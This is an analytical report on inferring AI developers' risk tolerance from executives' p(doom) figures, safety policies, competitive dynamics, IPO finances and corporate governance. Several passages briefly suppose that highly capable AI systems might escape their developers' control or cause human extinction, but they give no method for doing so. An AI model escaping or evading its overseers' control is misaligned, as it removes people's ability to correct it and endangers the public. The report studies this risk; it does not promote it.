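Company leaders do give probabilities in public, and an outsider might use these in place of the private estimate. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reported that when an interviewer at a September 2025 conference asked Amodei for his "p(doom)", industry slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity, he said he hated the term and then gave a figure. The Future of Life Institute has collected remarks by Altman and by Elon Musk, who founded the AI developer xAI. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, and Paul Christiano, OpenAI's former head of alignment, added theirs in September 2026 (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*).

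| Speaker and date | Words | Event | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, 2015 | AI will "probably, most likely, sort of lead to the end of the world" | End of the world | None given |
| Musk, September 2023 | "some chance – above zero – that AI will kill us all" | Everyone dies | None given |
| Musk, 2024 | "10-20% chance AI goes bad" | Unclear | None given |
| Amodei, September 2025 | "25% chance that things go really, really badly" | Unclear | None given |
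| Hubinger, September 2026 | ">10% within the next decade" | AI kills all humans | Ten years |
| Christiano, September 2026 | "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" | Permanent loss of control | "the very near term" |

Only Hubinger gives a number, an event and a time period. Musk's 2023 and 2024 remarks may describe different outcomes, because "goes bad" could include ones that leave most people alive, so the higher number in 2024 may not mean that his estimate rose. Amodei was answering a question about the destruction of humanity, but his phrase "really, really badly" could also cover a lasting dictatorship.

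What a risk estimate implies depends on the period it covers. A 10% chance over ten years is about 1% a year if the risk is the same every year, but Hubinger does not think it is. Hindustan Times' *'We really believe AI could kill all humans'* quotes him, from the same exchange, as saying that the risk from present models "is low" and that he worries about superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself. His estimate is "low" for the release of a current model and above 10% for the longer effort to build more capable systems. An observer who applied the larger figure to a single product launch would greatly exaggerate the risk that Hubinger thought the launch carried.

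None of these numbers is conditional on what the speaker's own company does, whereas r and q are. A leader's overall probability is an average of r and q, weighted by how likely the leader thinks the company is to go ahead. If Amodei were certain that Anthropic would keep building, his 25% would be his r for the whole effort, but q would still be unknown. Anthropic would be adding one percentage point of risk if q were 24%, and reducing the risk by five points if q were 30%.

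Some statements do carry conditions, which make them harder to compare. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that in January 2026 Amodei warned of a "real danger" of civilisation-level damage if nobody intervened quickly and sensibly. Later that year, in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he argued that careful choices could make the risks "very small". These remarks could both be consistent with his 25% estimate. For example, if the risk were 1% with careful choices and 50% without them, an overall estimate of 25% would mean he thought careful choices about as likely as not.

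A stated risk estimate may not be a probability in the ordinary sense. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) explains that, inside an AI company, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. A researcher who uses the number that way might be unable to say why it isn't 3% or 30%, so an analyst could not treat it as a precise estimate and infer a risk tolerance of at least 10%.

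Verbal ratings are even vaguer. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in 2025 that he was optimistic about the p(doom) scenarios but that the underlying risk was "pretty high". When a developer rates a risk as "low" or "very low" in a system card, the safety document that accompanies a model, readers cannot tell whether it means one in a hundred or one in a million unless the developer defines the words. The rating might also be relative to an earlier model, or assume that the safeguards work. If "low" means below 1% at one company and below 0.01% at another, the upper limits for the same rating differ by a factor of 100.

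Ratings can still be informative when one company uses the same scale repeatedly. If a developer released a model with a risk rated "very low" and then released another with the same risk rated "low", outsiders would learn that its stated estimate had risen and that it released the second model anyway. They still would not know the size of either estimate.

Finally, a leader's number may not have influenced any decision, unlike the figures EPA officials worked from. Amodei did not connect his 25% to any particular release in his interview. The people who approved Anthropic's models might have considered a narrower question, such as whether a model could help someone build a weapon, and never discussed p(doom).

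### Who gains from a frightening number

Many critics doubt that the leaders mean what they say. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, argues that AI executives talk about future catastrophe to draw attention away from present harms, such as discrimination and deepfakes, and from laws that might restrict their business. He points out that Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models in March 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, and that none of them observed one. By September, the president of the European Commission was repeating the industry's language about extinction. A few months later, he writes, she pushed to weaken much of the Act.

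Others suspect that such warnings are a sales pitch, because saying a product could end the world implies that it is powerful. Hubinger's post came weeks before a stock market listing that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, and Axios reported that many people saw the post as either a blunder or calculated "fear marketing".

Astral Codex Ten's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* gives the opposing case. It points out that people with nothing to sell are just as worried, citing a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. It also argues that AI company leaders held these views before they had companies to promote. Amodei was debating the danger from superintelligence in 2013, when he did not work in the technology industry. In February 2015, ten months before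 he started OpenAI, Altman called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence.

Some of the worried outsiders the blog names gave up or risked money to speak. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked losing $2 million in equity by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 prompted Hubinger's post, probably gave up millions.

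Kayser-Bril's evidence about timing is weak. The executives' warnings and the changes in European policy happened in the same period, but he does not show that the warnings caused the changes, and he doubts that the executives had a secret agreement. The strategy he describes should also appeal to every large AI company. But the Future of Life Institute found that Meta's leaders rarely discussed extreme risks, and that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called fears of extinction "complete B.S."

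The evidence for sincerity is also limited, because the people who gave up money left and no longer decide what the companies build. Amodei's and Altman's early remarks are good evidence of what they believed in 2013 and 2015, but weaker evidence of the estimates they use now that each runs a company with investors and a legal department. The evidence makes it likely that most of these leaders think catastrophe is a real possibility, but it does not establish that they act on the figures they quote.

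Someone who dismisses a company's warnings about risk as marketing has less reason to think that the company accepts extreme risks, although more reason to distrust it in general. Suppose a company follows a cap on r and goes ahead after its leader says publicly that r is 10%. If the leader is sincere, the cap is at least 10%. If the leader privately believes r is 1% and exaggerated to impress investors, the decision shows only that the cap is at least 1%.

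A developer that understates the risk appears to tolerate less of it than it does. In 2023 Altman spoke of "lights out for all of us", but by 2025 he was predicting that the arrival of superintelligence would feel "impressive but manageable". His estimate of the danger may have fallen. It may also have stayed the same while OpenAI gained more investors and customers to reassure, in which case the company was accepting far more risk in 2025 than his words suggested.

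## The developer's belief about what happens if it holds back is not observed

Suppose a developer published r, its estimate of the risk of catastrophe if it goes ahead, and everyone believed the figure. Outsiders still could not infer its risk tolerance from its decision to release, because they would not know q, its estimate of the risk if it holds back.

### One release, three tolerances

Take a developer that puts r at 25% and releases its model.

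| Developer's q | Added risk (r − q) | What the release shows if the developer follows the benefit rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25 points | It values the benefit at 25% or more of the loss from a catastrophe |
| 20% | 5 points | It values the benefit at 5% or more of that loss |
| 26% | −1 point | Nothing, since the release passes even with no benefit |

If q is zero, the developer believes the world would be safe without its model, and it accepts all 25 points of risk for the benefit. If q is 26%, a developer that refused to add any risk would make the same choice. If the developer's rule is a cap on r, its choice implies only that the cap is at least 25%, whichever row applies. An outsider doesn't know which row matches the developer's belief or which rule it follows.

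"Others will build it anyway" is a claim about q. Let x be the chance that a model causes a catastrophe, whoever builds it, and let p be the chance that a rival builds an equivalent model if the developer holds back. Assume for now that only one of them will build it. Then r = x, q = px, and the added risk is (1 − p)x. If x is 25% and p is 80%, the developer adds 5 percentage points of risk. If x is 90% and p is 95%, it adds 4.5 points. A developer with a 5-point cap on added risk could therefore release a model it expected to cause a catastrophe, if it was confident enough that a rival would otherwise build an equivalent one.

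A developer that considers itself more careful than its rivals can justify going ahead even more easily. If the rival's version would carry a 32.5% risk and p is still 80%, q is 26% and the added risk is negative. Several developers can each believe this about the others, but they cannot all be right.

The argument assumes that the developer's model would replace the rival's. If the rival will instead build its model regardless, and each model carries an independent 20% risk, then holding back leaves a 20% risk and going ahead adds 16 percentage points, for a total of 36% (1 − 0.8 × 0.8). Which assumption fits depends on the danger. Once attackers can freely use one model that finds software flaws, a second equivalent model gives them little more. But each highly capable system that might escape its developer's control adds a separate risk.

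### Why nobody can check the belief

When a developer releases a model, no one observes what would have happened if it had held back, so no later event can show whether its q was right.

Each developer's q also depends on what the others do, and theirs depend on what it does. Suppose two developers face a 0% risk of catastrophe if neither builds a model, 20% if one does and 25% if both do. Each values building at 10% of the loss from a catastrophe. If the first expects the second to build, its q is 20% and building would add 5 points, so it builds. If it expects the second to hold back, its q is zero and building would add 20 points, so it holds back. The second developer reasons the same way, so both building and both holding back are stable outcomes.

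The two outcomes come from the same tolerance, the same benefit and the same technology. Only the expectations differ.

Holding back can also change what rivals do. A developer that expects a public pause to persuade competitors or governments to act will have a lower q than one that expects competitors to take its customers and carry on, even if both are equally afraid of catastrophe.

### Company rules that depend on rivals

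Two companies have written this reasoning into their safety policies. OpenAI writes in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first "rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has actually changed", publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that the adjustment "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

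The third condition amounts to a cap on added risk, but it uses the word "meaningfully" instead of a number. The trigger is easier to check, because outsiders can see whether a rival has released a system and do not have to trust OpenAI's forecast of what a rival might do. OpenAI later published its Frontier Governance Framework to meet new legal requirements, and described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach.

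Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy relies more on forecasts. In a 2024 version, Anthropic affirmed its commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that unconditional pledge. Anthropic now separates the plans it expects to carry out whatever its rivals do from stricter safeguards that it recommends for the whole industry but will not promise to adopt alone. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and adds that this situation "has not yet arisen".

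Three commitments in the new policy depend on competitors. The first two apply to "highly capable" models, which version 3.0 defined as models that can compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one year.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
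| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make that argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

None of these covers a close competitor with weak safeguards, the situation Anthropic gave as its reason for the rewrite. In that case the policy does not commit Anthropic to any delay, however high r is.

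Anthropic has revised the policy several times since. In version 3.1, from April 2026, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it could still pause development whenever it thought this appropriate. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, keeps the same three commitments and adds that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in cases they do not cover. It also redefines a highly capable model as one that could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or one whose contribution to research has probably helped to double the pace of AI progress. The statement about pausing shows that Anthropic is willing to hold back, but an outsider cannot derive a limit on risk from it.

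The policy could make q easier to observe in one case. If Anthropic judges the risk from the whole industry to be high, and justifies going ahead partly because competitors would impose that risk anyway, it must publish what it knows about those competitors' capabilities and safeguards and explain how the comparison affected its decision. If the comparison plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report. Anthropic does not have to state q as a number, and it may redact sensitive details.

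People disagree about how much the rewrite changed. Holden Karnofsky, who led it, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that earlier versions had always warned that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He accepts that the company was responsible for the impression that it had committed to pausing alone. A reader objected in the comments that a policy meant to be conditional could have said so, and called the change massive.

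The disagreement affects what we can infer about Anthropic's risk tolerance from the policy. If the reader is right, Anthropic replaced a limit on its own risk with a limit on added risk, and became willing to accept more total risk. If Karnofsky is right, its tolerance may not have changed, and Anthropic only spelled out a condition it had always relied on. A third possibility is that its tolerance stayed the same while its q rose as competitors caught up. The text of the policy is consistent with all three explanations.

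According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, Anthropic had another reason for the change. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached a higher capability threshold would have triggered costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it. If that incentive had any effect, a release under the old policy is weaker evidence that Anthropic thought the model was below the threshold.

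### A race between paid volunteers

Companies may respond to rivals whatever their attitude to risk. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested this with online volunteers, who played in pairs as companies competing for technological supremacy. In each round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more right away. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had advanced further by the end won 100 units of experimental money, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

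Only a winner or a tied player could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything the player had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, which was fixed for each pair. Before the race, each player also picked one of six gambles, ranging from a sure payment to a coin toss between 2 and 70 units, as a measure of their general willingness to take risks.

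Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished. Their main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs and 2,888 decisions from the second round onwards. Players chose unsafe development 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. The preregistered comparison, between 60% and 90%, showed no significant difference. The researchers added the 10% version after the first results departed from their model's predictions.

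The players' choices of gamble did not predict their choices in the race. The estimates are precise enough to rule out a large effect. Even at the top of the 95% range, the odds of choosing unsafe development would be about 30% higher for players who picked the riskiest gamble than for those who picked the safest.

The payoffs help to explain why. In a nine-round race, the expected length, with a maximum risk of 90%, two players who always choose safe development earn 59 units each. If one of them chooses unsafe development once, that player wins the whole prize and faces only a 10% chance of a setback, for an average of about 99 units. Even quite cautious people would do that. But if both always choose unsafe development, each earns an average of 6.8 units. An observer who assumed that each choice reflected the player's attitude to risk would conclude that many of these players were reckless.

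The opponent's previous choice was a better predictor of a player's decision. In one version of the analysis, a player's odds of choosing unsafe development were about 2.4 times as high after the opponent had chosen it. The link was weaker in the preregistered analysis, which allowed each pair its own baseline, and fell just short of statistical significance. The evidence for the effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is weaker. Players who were behind chose unsafe development more often if both players had chosen safe development in the previous round, but the estimated effect was reversed for players who had just chosen unsafe development themselves. The researchers found these patterns after their planned tests had failed, and they caution against interpreting them as causal.

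The model built to interpret the results includes two strategies that copy the opponent's last move. One starts with safe development and the other with unsafe. Two players using the same one of these strategies will repeat their first move for the whole race. An outsider who saw only the later rounds would attribute opposite attitudes to players who differed only in their first move.

The experiment does not test beliefs about q directly. A rival's unsafe choices could reduce a player's chance of winning but never raised that player's risk of a setback, whereas a catastrophe caused by one AI developer could harm everybody. The volunteers also played for only a few pounds, so the size of these effects would be a poor guide to how executives behave. Still, the experiment shows that people can make risky choices in a race for reasons that a separate measure of their risk preferences does not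 capture. Economic models in which several firms divide their effort between safety and speed address the same problem in theory.

### Who has to wait when a developer withholds a model

A developer's q also depends on how soon others could get the same capability and what they would do with it. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this for an existing system that could serve both attackers and defenders. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies, can steal the system, copy its abilities by training on its answers, or use a foreign equivalent. Defenders, such as hospitals and the volunteers who maintain open-source software, often cannot. A third group, opportunistic attackers, acts mainly when access is easy.

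In the baseline example, Commey assumes for illustration that sophisticated attackers need an average of 1.05 years to find an adequate substitute for the withheld model, and defenders need 1.43 years. Commey also assumes that each group's chance of finding a substitute stays constant over time. After a year, about 61% of the sophisticated attackers would have a substitute, compared with about 50% of the defenders, so withholding would delay the defenders more than the attackers it was aimed at.

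Withholding the model stops most opportunistic attackers, because they have few other ways to get the capability. "Others will have it anyway" can therefore be nearly true of a hostile state but false of an amateur. A developer that uses the same q for every danger may overestimate how much of the risk would exist without its model.

Commey also calculates the chance that giving the model to selected defenders first will help them. They must put protections in place before sophisticated attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy at a rate of μ per year, attackers find substitutes at a rate of λ per year, and the head start lasts τ years, the chance is

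μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

With baseline values of μ = 2.5 and λ = 0.95, a one-year head start succeeds about 70% of the time. If defenders are slow (μ = 0.5) and attackers fast (λ = 4), it succeeds 11% of the time, and a longer head start could not raise that above one in nine. So the length of a delay is a poor measure of how much risk it removed.

The best policy in Commey's model depends on the assumptions. Commey compared controlled access, a head start for defenders, and two kinds of open release, in which anyone can download the AI model, across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Controlled access was best in 18.3% of them, but in 7.7% when he narrowed the range of assumptions and 32.3% when he widened it. His model takes the social cost of a catastrophe as an input and leaves out the risk that the AI system escapes control, so it can help estimate only part of q.

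### Facts that could limit an assumed q

The most useful public fact is how far ahead a developer is. Commey cites July 2026 tests of hacking ability by the UK government's AI Security Institute, in which the leading downloadable models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In the institute's evaluations between January and September 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

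A lead of this size restricts what a developer can plausibly claim. Suppose that releasing a model carries a 25% risk of catastrophe over the next year, spread evenly, and that an equally dangerous rival model would arrive after L months if the developer held. Holding would then leave the danger in place for only the last 12 − L months, so

q = 1 − 0.75^((12 − L) ÷ 12).

A seven-month lead gives a q of about 11%, and a four-month lead gives about 17%. The developer would add roughly 14 points of risk in the first case and 7 or 8 in the second. To justify a q of 20%, it would need a lead of less than three months. To justify 26%, it would have to argue that the rival's model was more dangerous than its own.

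Relying on the measured gap can make the estimate of q too low or too high. A competitor with a closed model may be only weeks behind, which would make q higher. But competitors learn from the leader's released models, partly by training on their answers, so they might take longer to catch up if the leader held back, which would make q lower. Matching a score is also easier than putting a model to use. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, published the weights of its Kimi K3 model (the files needed to run it) eleven days after announcing it in July 2026, but it recommends running the model on at least 64 specialised chips, which few small groups have.

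Outsiders can also compare what a company tells different audiences. A developer that tells investors it is a year ahead and tells regulators that rivals are weeks behind contradicts itself if both statements are about the same capability. Commey proposes that before deciding on a release, developers name each group it would affect, list that group's other routes to the capability, and estimate how long each route would take. He lists six quantities that nobody has measured, starting with the time sophisticated actors need to obtain a substitute by any route. If developers published such estimates in advance, outsiders could check them when a rival's model arrived.

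When a developer does hold back, observers can check its belief more directly by seeing whether rivals slow down, carry on or speed up. Anthropic's and OpenAI's delays in 2026 provide a few cases, but a rival's response to a delay of a few weeks may be a poor guide to what it would do if a competitor stopped for a year.

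## Commercial constraints, internal divisions and the public audience

A developer can judge a model too dangerous to release and release it anyway, because it cannot afford a delay or because the people who see the danger don't make the decision. It can also withhold a model that it considers safe to impress regulators. To infer a developer's risk tolerance from a decision, outsiders need to know what the alternatives would have cost, who made the decision and whom the developer hoped to impress.

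### Whether the developer could afford to wait

A hypothetical developer has $6 billion in cash. It is contracted to pay $4 billion a month for rented computing power and earns $3 billion a month from its existing models. A new model would raise its revenue to $5 billion a month. If the developer holds the model back, it loses $1 billion a month and runs out of cash after six months.

The developer's staff estimate that releasing the model now would add two percentage points of catastrophe risk, and that more work on safeguards would remove that added risk. If the work takes three months, the developer can wait and lose $6 billion in revenue. If it takes nine months, the developer, worth $500 billion, would go bankrupt before finishing.

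| Time the safeguards need | Cost of holding | What a release shows under the benefit rule |
|---|---|---|
| Three months | $6 billion | The developer values a catastrophe at $300 billion or less |
| Nine months | $500 billion | The developer values a catastrophe at $25 trillion or less |

The developer in the first row gives so little weight to harm outside the company that it counts a catastrophe as a smaller loss than the company's market value, while the developer in the second row might care a great deal about the public. Both release the same model at the same risk, so an observer who didn't know how much cash each had could easily mistake one for the other.

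Bankruptcy is still an alternative, and Amodei's promise that Anthropic would stop if necessary would mean little if it did not apply when stopping would bankrupt the company. But creditors might sell a bankrupt developer's models and chips to a less careful rival. A developer that expected this would have a higher q and less reason to accept bankruptcy.

The developer also chose to sign the rental contracts. If they force it to release in June, the release shows little about its risk tolerance. Signing them may show more, because the developer knew they would make a long pause harder. But it may have signed because it thought a careful developer without enough chips would lose its influence over the rest of the industry.

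### Anthropic's room to wait

Anthropic's finances became public on 26 October 2026, when it published its S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public. Anthropic had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. After Anthropic amended the filing in November, its contractual obligations came to $895.4 billion, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026). CNA's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing* reports that Anthropic must make many of its computing payments regardless of how much capacity it uses.

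If the $895.4 billion fell due evenly over seven years, Anthropic would owe about $128 billion a year. Its reserves at the end of June would have covered roughly one year of these payments even with no revenue. It earned $16.8 billion in the third quarter and raised more money by listing its shares in November. Anthropic could therefore have afforded to delay a model by a few weeks.

A delay of a year or more in releasing new models, however, could cause Anthropic's sales to fall quickly. More than 80% of its revenue in its last reported quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Anthropic also warned that slower growth could strain its liquidity and raise the risk of default under its financing agreements, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports. If it defaulted, lenders might act before it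 ran out of cash.

An outsider can treat Anthropic's release of a model as a fairly free choice if a few more weeks of work would have made the model safer. If that work would have taken two years, the outsider could infer much less about Anthropic's risk tolerance from the release.

### What a hold costs

Under the benefit rule, a hold shows that the developer believed the added risk was at least b. A developer that values a catastrophe at $10 trillion and gives up $100 million need only believe that going ahead would add a 1-in-100,000 chance of catastrophe. If it gives up $8 billion, it must believe that the added chance is at least 1 in 1,250. If its new data centre was going to open late anyway, the developer gives up nothing by holding, so the hold reveals nothing about how large it believed the risk was.

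Anthropic said in the S-1 that it had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, of a new model for more than a month to better protect the model's weights from theft. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that the company warned such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors. Yeni Şafak reports that Anthropic also warned in the filing that safety measures "could slow our capability gains" compared with rivals that accept no such limits.

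This wording indicates that the delay had a cost but not how large it was. Companies preparing to go public commonly disclose many risks, as the finance professor Jay Ritter points out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Warning investors about a possible loss protects a company if the loss occurs, so companies have a reason to mention even small ones.

Amodei announced a six-week delay on 30 November, probably the same one, and called it "substantial" because US developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to an Associated Press report on WPXI. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead. But delaying pretraining by six weeks does not have to delay the finished model by as much. Anthropic can use the chips to serve customers or run experiments in the meantime, and its researchers may start the run with better methods.

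A critic on the blog Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. The critic accepts that Anthropic probably moved something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. That risk makes the S-1 better evidence of a delay than the essay, though neither shows what Anthropic would have done without its security concerns.

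Anthropic also held back a model called Mythos earlier in the year, and Amodei later said this had probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If he is right, that hold set Anthropic back more than the pretraining delay did and is stronger evidence of caution. But this is his own estimate, made while he was defending the company.

### The share price on 30 November

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9%, from $91.88 to $106.45, on the day Amodei announced the delay. They should have fallen if investors expected the delay to hurt the company, so the price change does not seem to offer an independent measure of the delay's cost.

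The index company MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes after trading closed the same day, so funds that track those indexes had to buy the shares. EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI’s Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026) reports that the price had already risen about 11% on the previous trading day, before the essay appeared. *AI安全框架与MSCI纳入提振Anthropic股价* (2026), a Chinese market report from CFi.CN, also lists new recommendations from investment banks among the causes. The German report *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026) says that shares in several cybersecurity companies also rose by 8% to 12% that day, and adds that nobody can prove the essay caused Anthropic's rise.

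Joining an index does not guarantee a rise either. The Standard's *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride* (2026) reports that SpaceX's shares fell nearly 7% on the day they joined the Nasdaq 100 in July. Subtracting a standard "index effect" from Anthropic's 15.9% would therefore not isolate the effect of the essay.

Investors could also have read about a delay five weeks earlier, in the S-1. If they had already allowed for it when the shares began trading, the price on 30 November would reflect only what was new in the essay.

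Even without these complications, the cost of the delay would be hard to see in the share price. Anthropic was worth roughly $1.6 trillion before the rise, judging from its share price and reported value on its first day of trading. Six weeks of revenue at its third-quarter pace is about $8 billion, or 0.5% of that, and the share price had ranged from $73.85 to $115.10 in less than two weeks. The Tech Trenches critic concedes that the index purchases make it impossible to say how much of the rise came from the essay, but still concludes that investors did not see the delay as a cost. The price cannot show this, because investors could have expected a loss of several billion dollars and the shares could still have risen for other reasons.

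### Safety as a choice or as a concession

This report has so far treated the developer as a single decision-maker with one risk tolerance, but people inside a company disagree. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic acknowledged in a blog post that some of its senior leaders and many of its employees had signed a letter on pacing AI development. At that point, the company itself had indicated only that it might go further in future.

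In *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, describes two situations in which a company might give up some usefulness for safety. In the first, the "rushed reasonable developer", the company shares the values and beliefs of the people worried about catastrophe, but something forces it to keep building, such as a competitor a year behind whose success it thinks would be disastrous. In the second, "limited political will", the company cares much less about the risk, but worried people have some power over it. For example, its employees might threaten to quit.

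Both kinds of developer can adopt the same safeguards. In a hypothetical example, three safeguards cost $1 billion each. Safeguard A cuts the risk of catastrophe by 1 percentage point, B by 0.5 and C by 0.1.

| Developer | How it decides | What it adopts |
|---|---|---|
| Rushed but reasonable | Pays up to $5 billion to remove one point of risk | A and B |
| Under pressure from expert staff | Concedes $2 billion and lets them choose | A and B |
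| Under pressure from the public | Spends $1 billion on the only safeguard that people have heard of | C |

If an analyst knows that the first developer is choosing freely, they can infer from its decisions that it values removing a point of risk at between $2 billion and $10 billion. The second developer makes the same decisions but may see no value in either safeguard. Its $2 billion reflects how much trouble its staff could cause, and it would drop both safeguards if the staff lost their influence. The third is consistently trying to satisfy the public, but an outside analyst might think its decisions are incoherent because it has bought the least effective safeguard and ignored the best.

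Shlegeris argues that cases where the pressure comes from people with different beliefs about what makes AI safe may be more important than simple compromises. Regulators, governments and poorly informed employees can all exert this pressure. A developer that responds to it adopts the measures these people recognise as safe, and their view of a measure may have little to do with how much it reduces risk.

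He also argues that a rushed but reasonable developer will tend to spend more on safety as it becomes more powerful, because extra speed is worth less to it. A developer that makes only the safety concessions its staff demand does not have this reason to spend more. He expects the effect to be weak in practice, because advances spread between companies through products, hiring, conversation and hacking.

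### A majority that contradicts itself

A company's decisions may be inconsistent even if every group inside it is consistent. Suppose three groups have equal influence over whether to release a model fully (R), release it only to selected users (L) or hold it back (H).

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | R | L | H |
| Safety staff | L | H | R |
| Investors | H | R | L |

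Each ranking is reasonable. The leaders want revenue. The safety staff want defenders to have the model first, and would rather hold it than release it to everyone. The investors fear lawsuits, so they prefer to hold the model, but if the company takes that risk, they want the income from a full release.

Leaders and investors prefer R to L, leaders and staff prefer L to H, and staff and investors prefer H to R. So whichever option the company picks, two of the three groups would prefer the same alternative.

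The outcome depends on the order in which the company compares the options.

| First comparison | Winner | Compared next with | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| R and L | R | H | Hold |
| L and H | L | R | Full release |
| H and R | H | L | Restricted release |

If the company faced this choice three times in a year and started with a different comparison each time, it could make three different decisions about models with the same risks and benefits. No stable rule would fit all three decisions, even though none of the groups had changed its mind.

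The cycle arises only because the investors like the middle option least. If they ranked the options H, L, R, a majority would prefer L to each alternative, and the order would not matter. People who differ only in how cautious they are will seldom rank the middle option last, so true cycles may be rare. Inconsistency probably comes more often from a change in who has influence, for example after a run of resignations.

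Votes within a company are also seldom equal. At Anthropic, one special share gives the founders 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, according to thezvi. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, elects directors who will make up most of the board. But thezvi notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Anthropic's directors must also weigh shareholders' interests against the company's public-benefit purpose, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026).

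Ordinary shareholders thus have little formal power over a release, and Anthropic's decisions are more likely to reflect its founders' judgement than a compromise with investors. But investors and employees can influence the founders without a vote, because the founders need investors to keep buying shares and employees to keep working at the company.

### Choosing in front of an audience

Developers also know that governments, rivals, customers and employees draw conclusions from what they do. *The Empirical Implications of Privacy-Aware Choice* (Cummings, Echenique and Wierman, 2014) proves that observers can infer little from the choices of people who know they are being observed. In its example, Alice would like to follow one political blog but follows another to hide her views from someone who is monitoring her.

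In their model, an observer sees a person choose one option, x, from a menu and infers that she prefers x to everything else on it. The person cares about the pair (x, B), where B is the set of preferences that the observer will attribute to her. Cummings and colleagues make two assumptions about how she ranks these pairs:

- For the same option, she prefers to reveal less.
- She has a true ranking of the options. If she prefers x to y when both reveal the same thing, she prefers x to y whatever they reveal, as long as it is the same for both.

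They prove that, even so, any set of choices is compatible with any true ranking.

This happens because each assumption compares pairs that share either an option or a set of inferences, and real choices never offer such a comparison. Whether someone picks "release" or "hold", she appears to prefer the one she picked, so the option and the inference change together. The assumptions don't limit how much she may care about the difference between the two inferences, so that concern can always outweigh her true preference. Offering her other menus doesn't help, because observers would infer something different from the same option on each one.

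A developer's decision to release or hold a model always has a possible explanation other than its risk tolerance. Cummings and colleagues call this other explanation an "alibi". A reckless developer that wants to release a model might hold it so that regulators do not conclude it puts sales first, and a cautious one that wants to hold a model might release it so that investors do not conclude it is falling behind.

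A developer seeking publicity violates the first assumption, because it wants to reveal more about itself. The inference still fails, because dropping an assumption allows more explanations of the same choices without ruling out any that already fitted.

Cummings and colleagues offer a way forward by assuming a specific form for the chooser's concern about appearances. In their additive model, each option has a fixed value, and the chooser incurs a fixed penalty for each alternative that she appears to rank below it. Suppose that a release is worth 10 to a developer and a hold is worth 6, and that appearing to prefer release to hold carries a penalty of 5. In public, a release is worth 10 − 5 = 5, so the developer holds, though it would release in private. Because the values and penalties stay the same from one menu to the next, some sets of choices cannot fit the model, and Cummings and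 colleagues describe a test that detects them.

To estimate the penalty for a real developer, an outsider would want to compare the developer's public decisions with similar ones it expected to stay secret. But outsiders mostly learn about secret decisions from leaks or legal disclosures, and a developer that expects these may already act as if its decisions were public.

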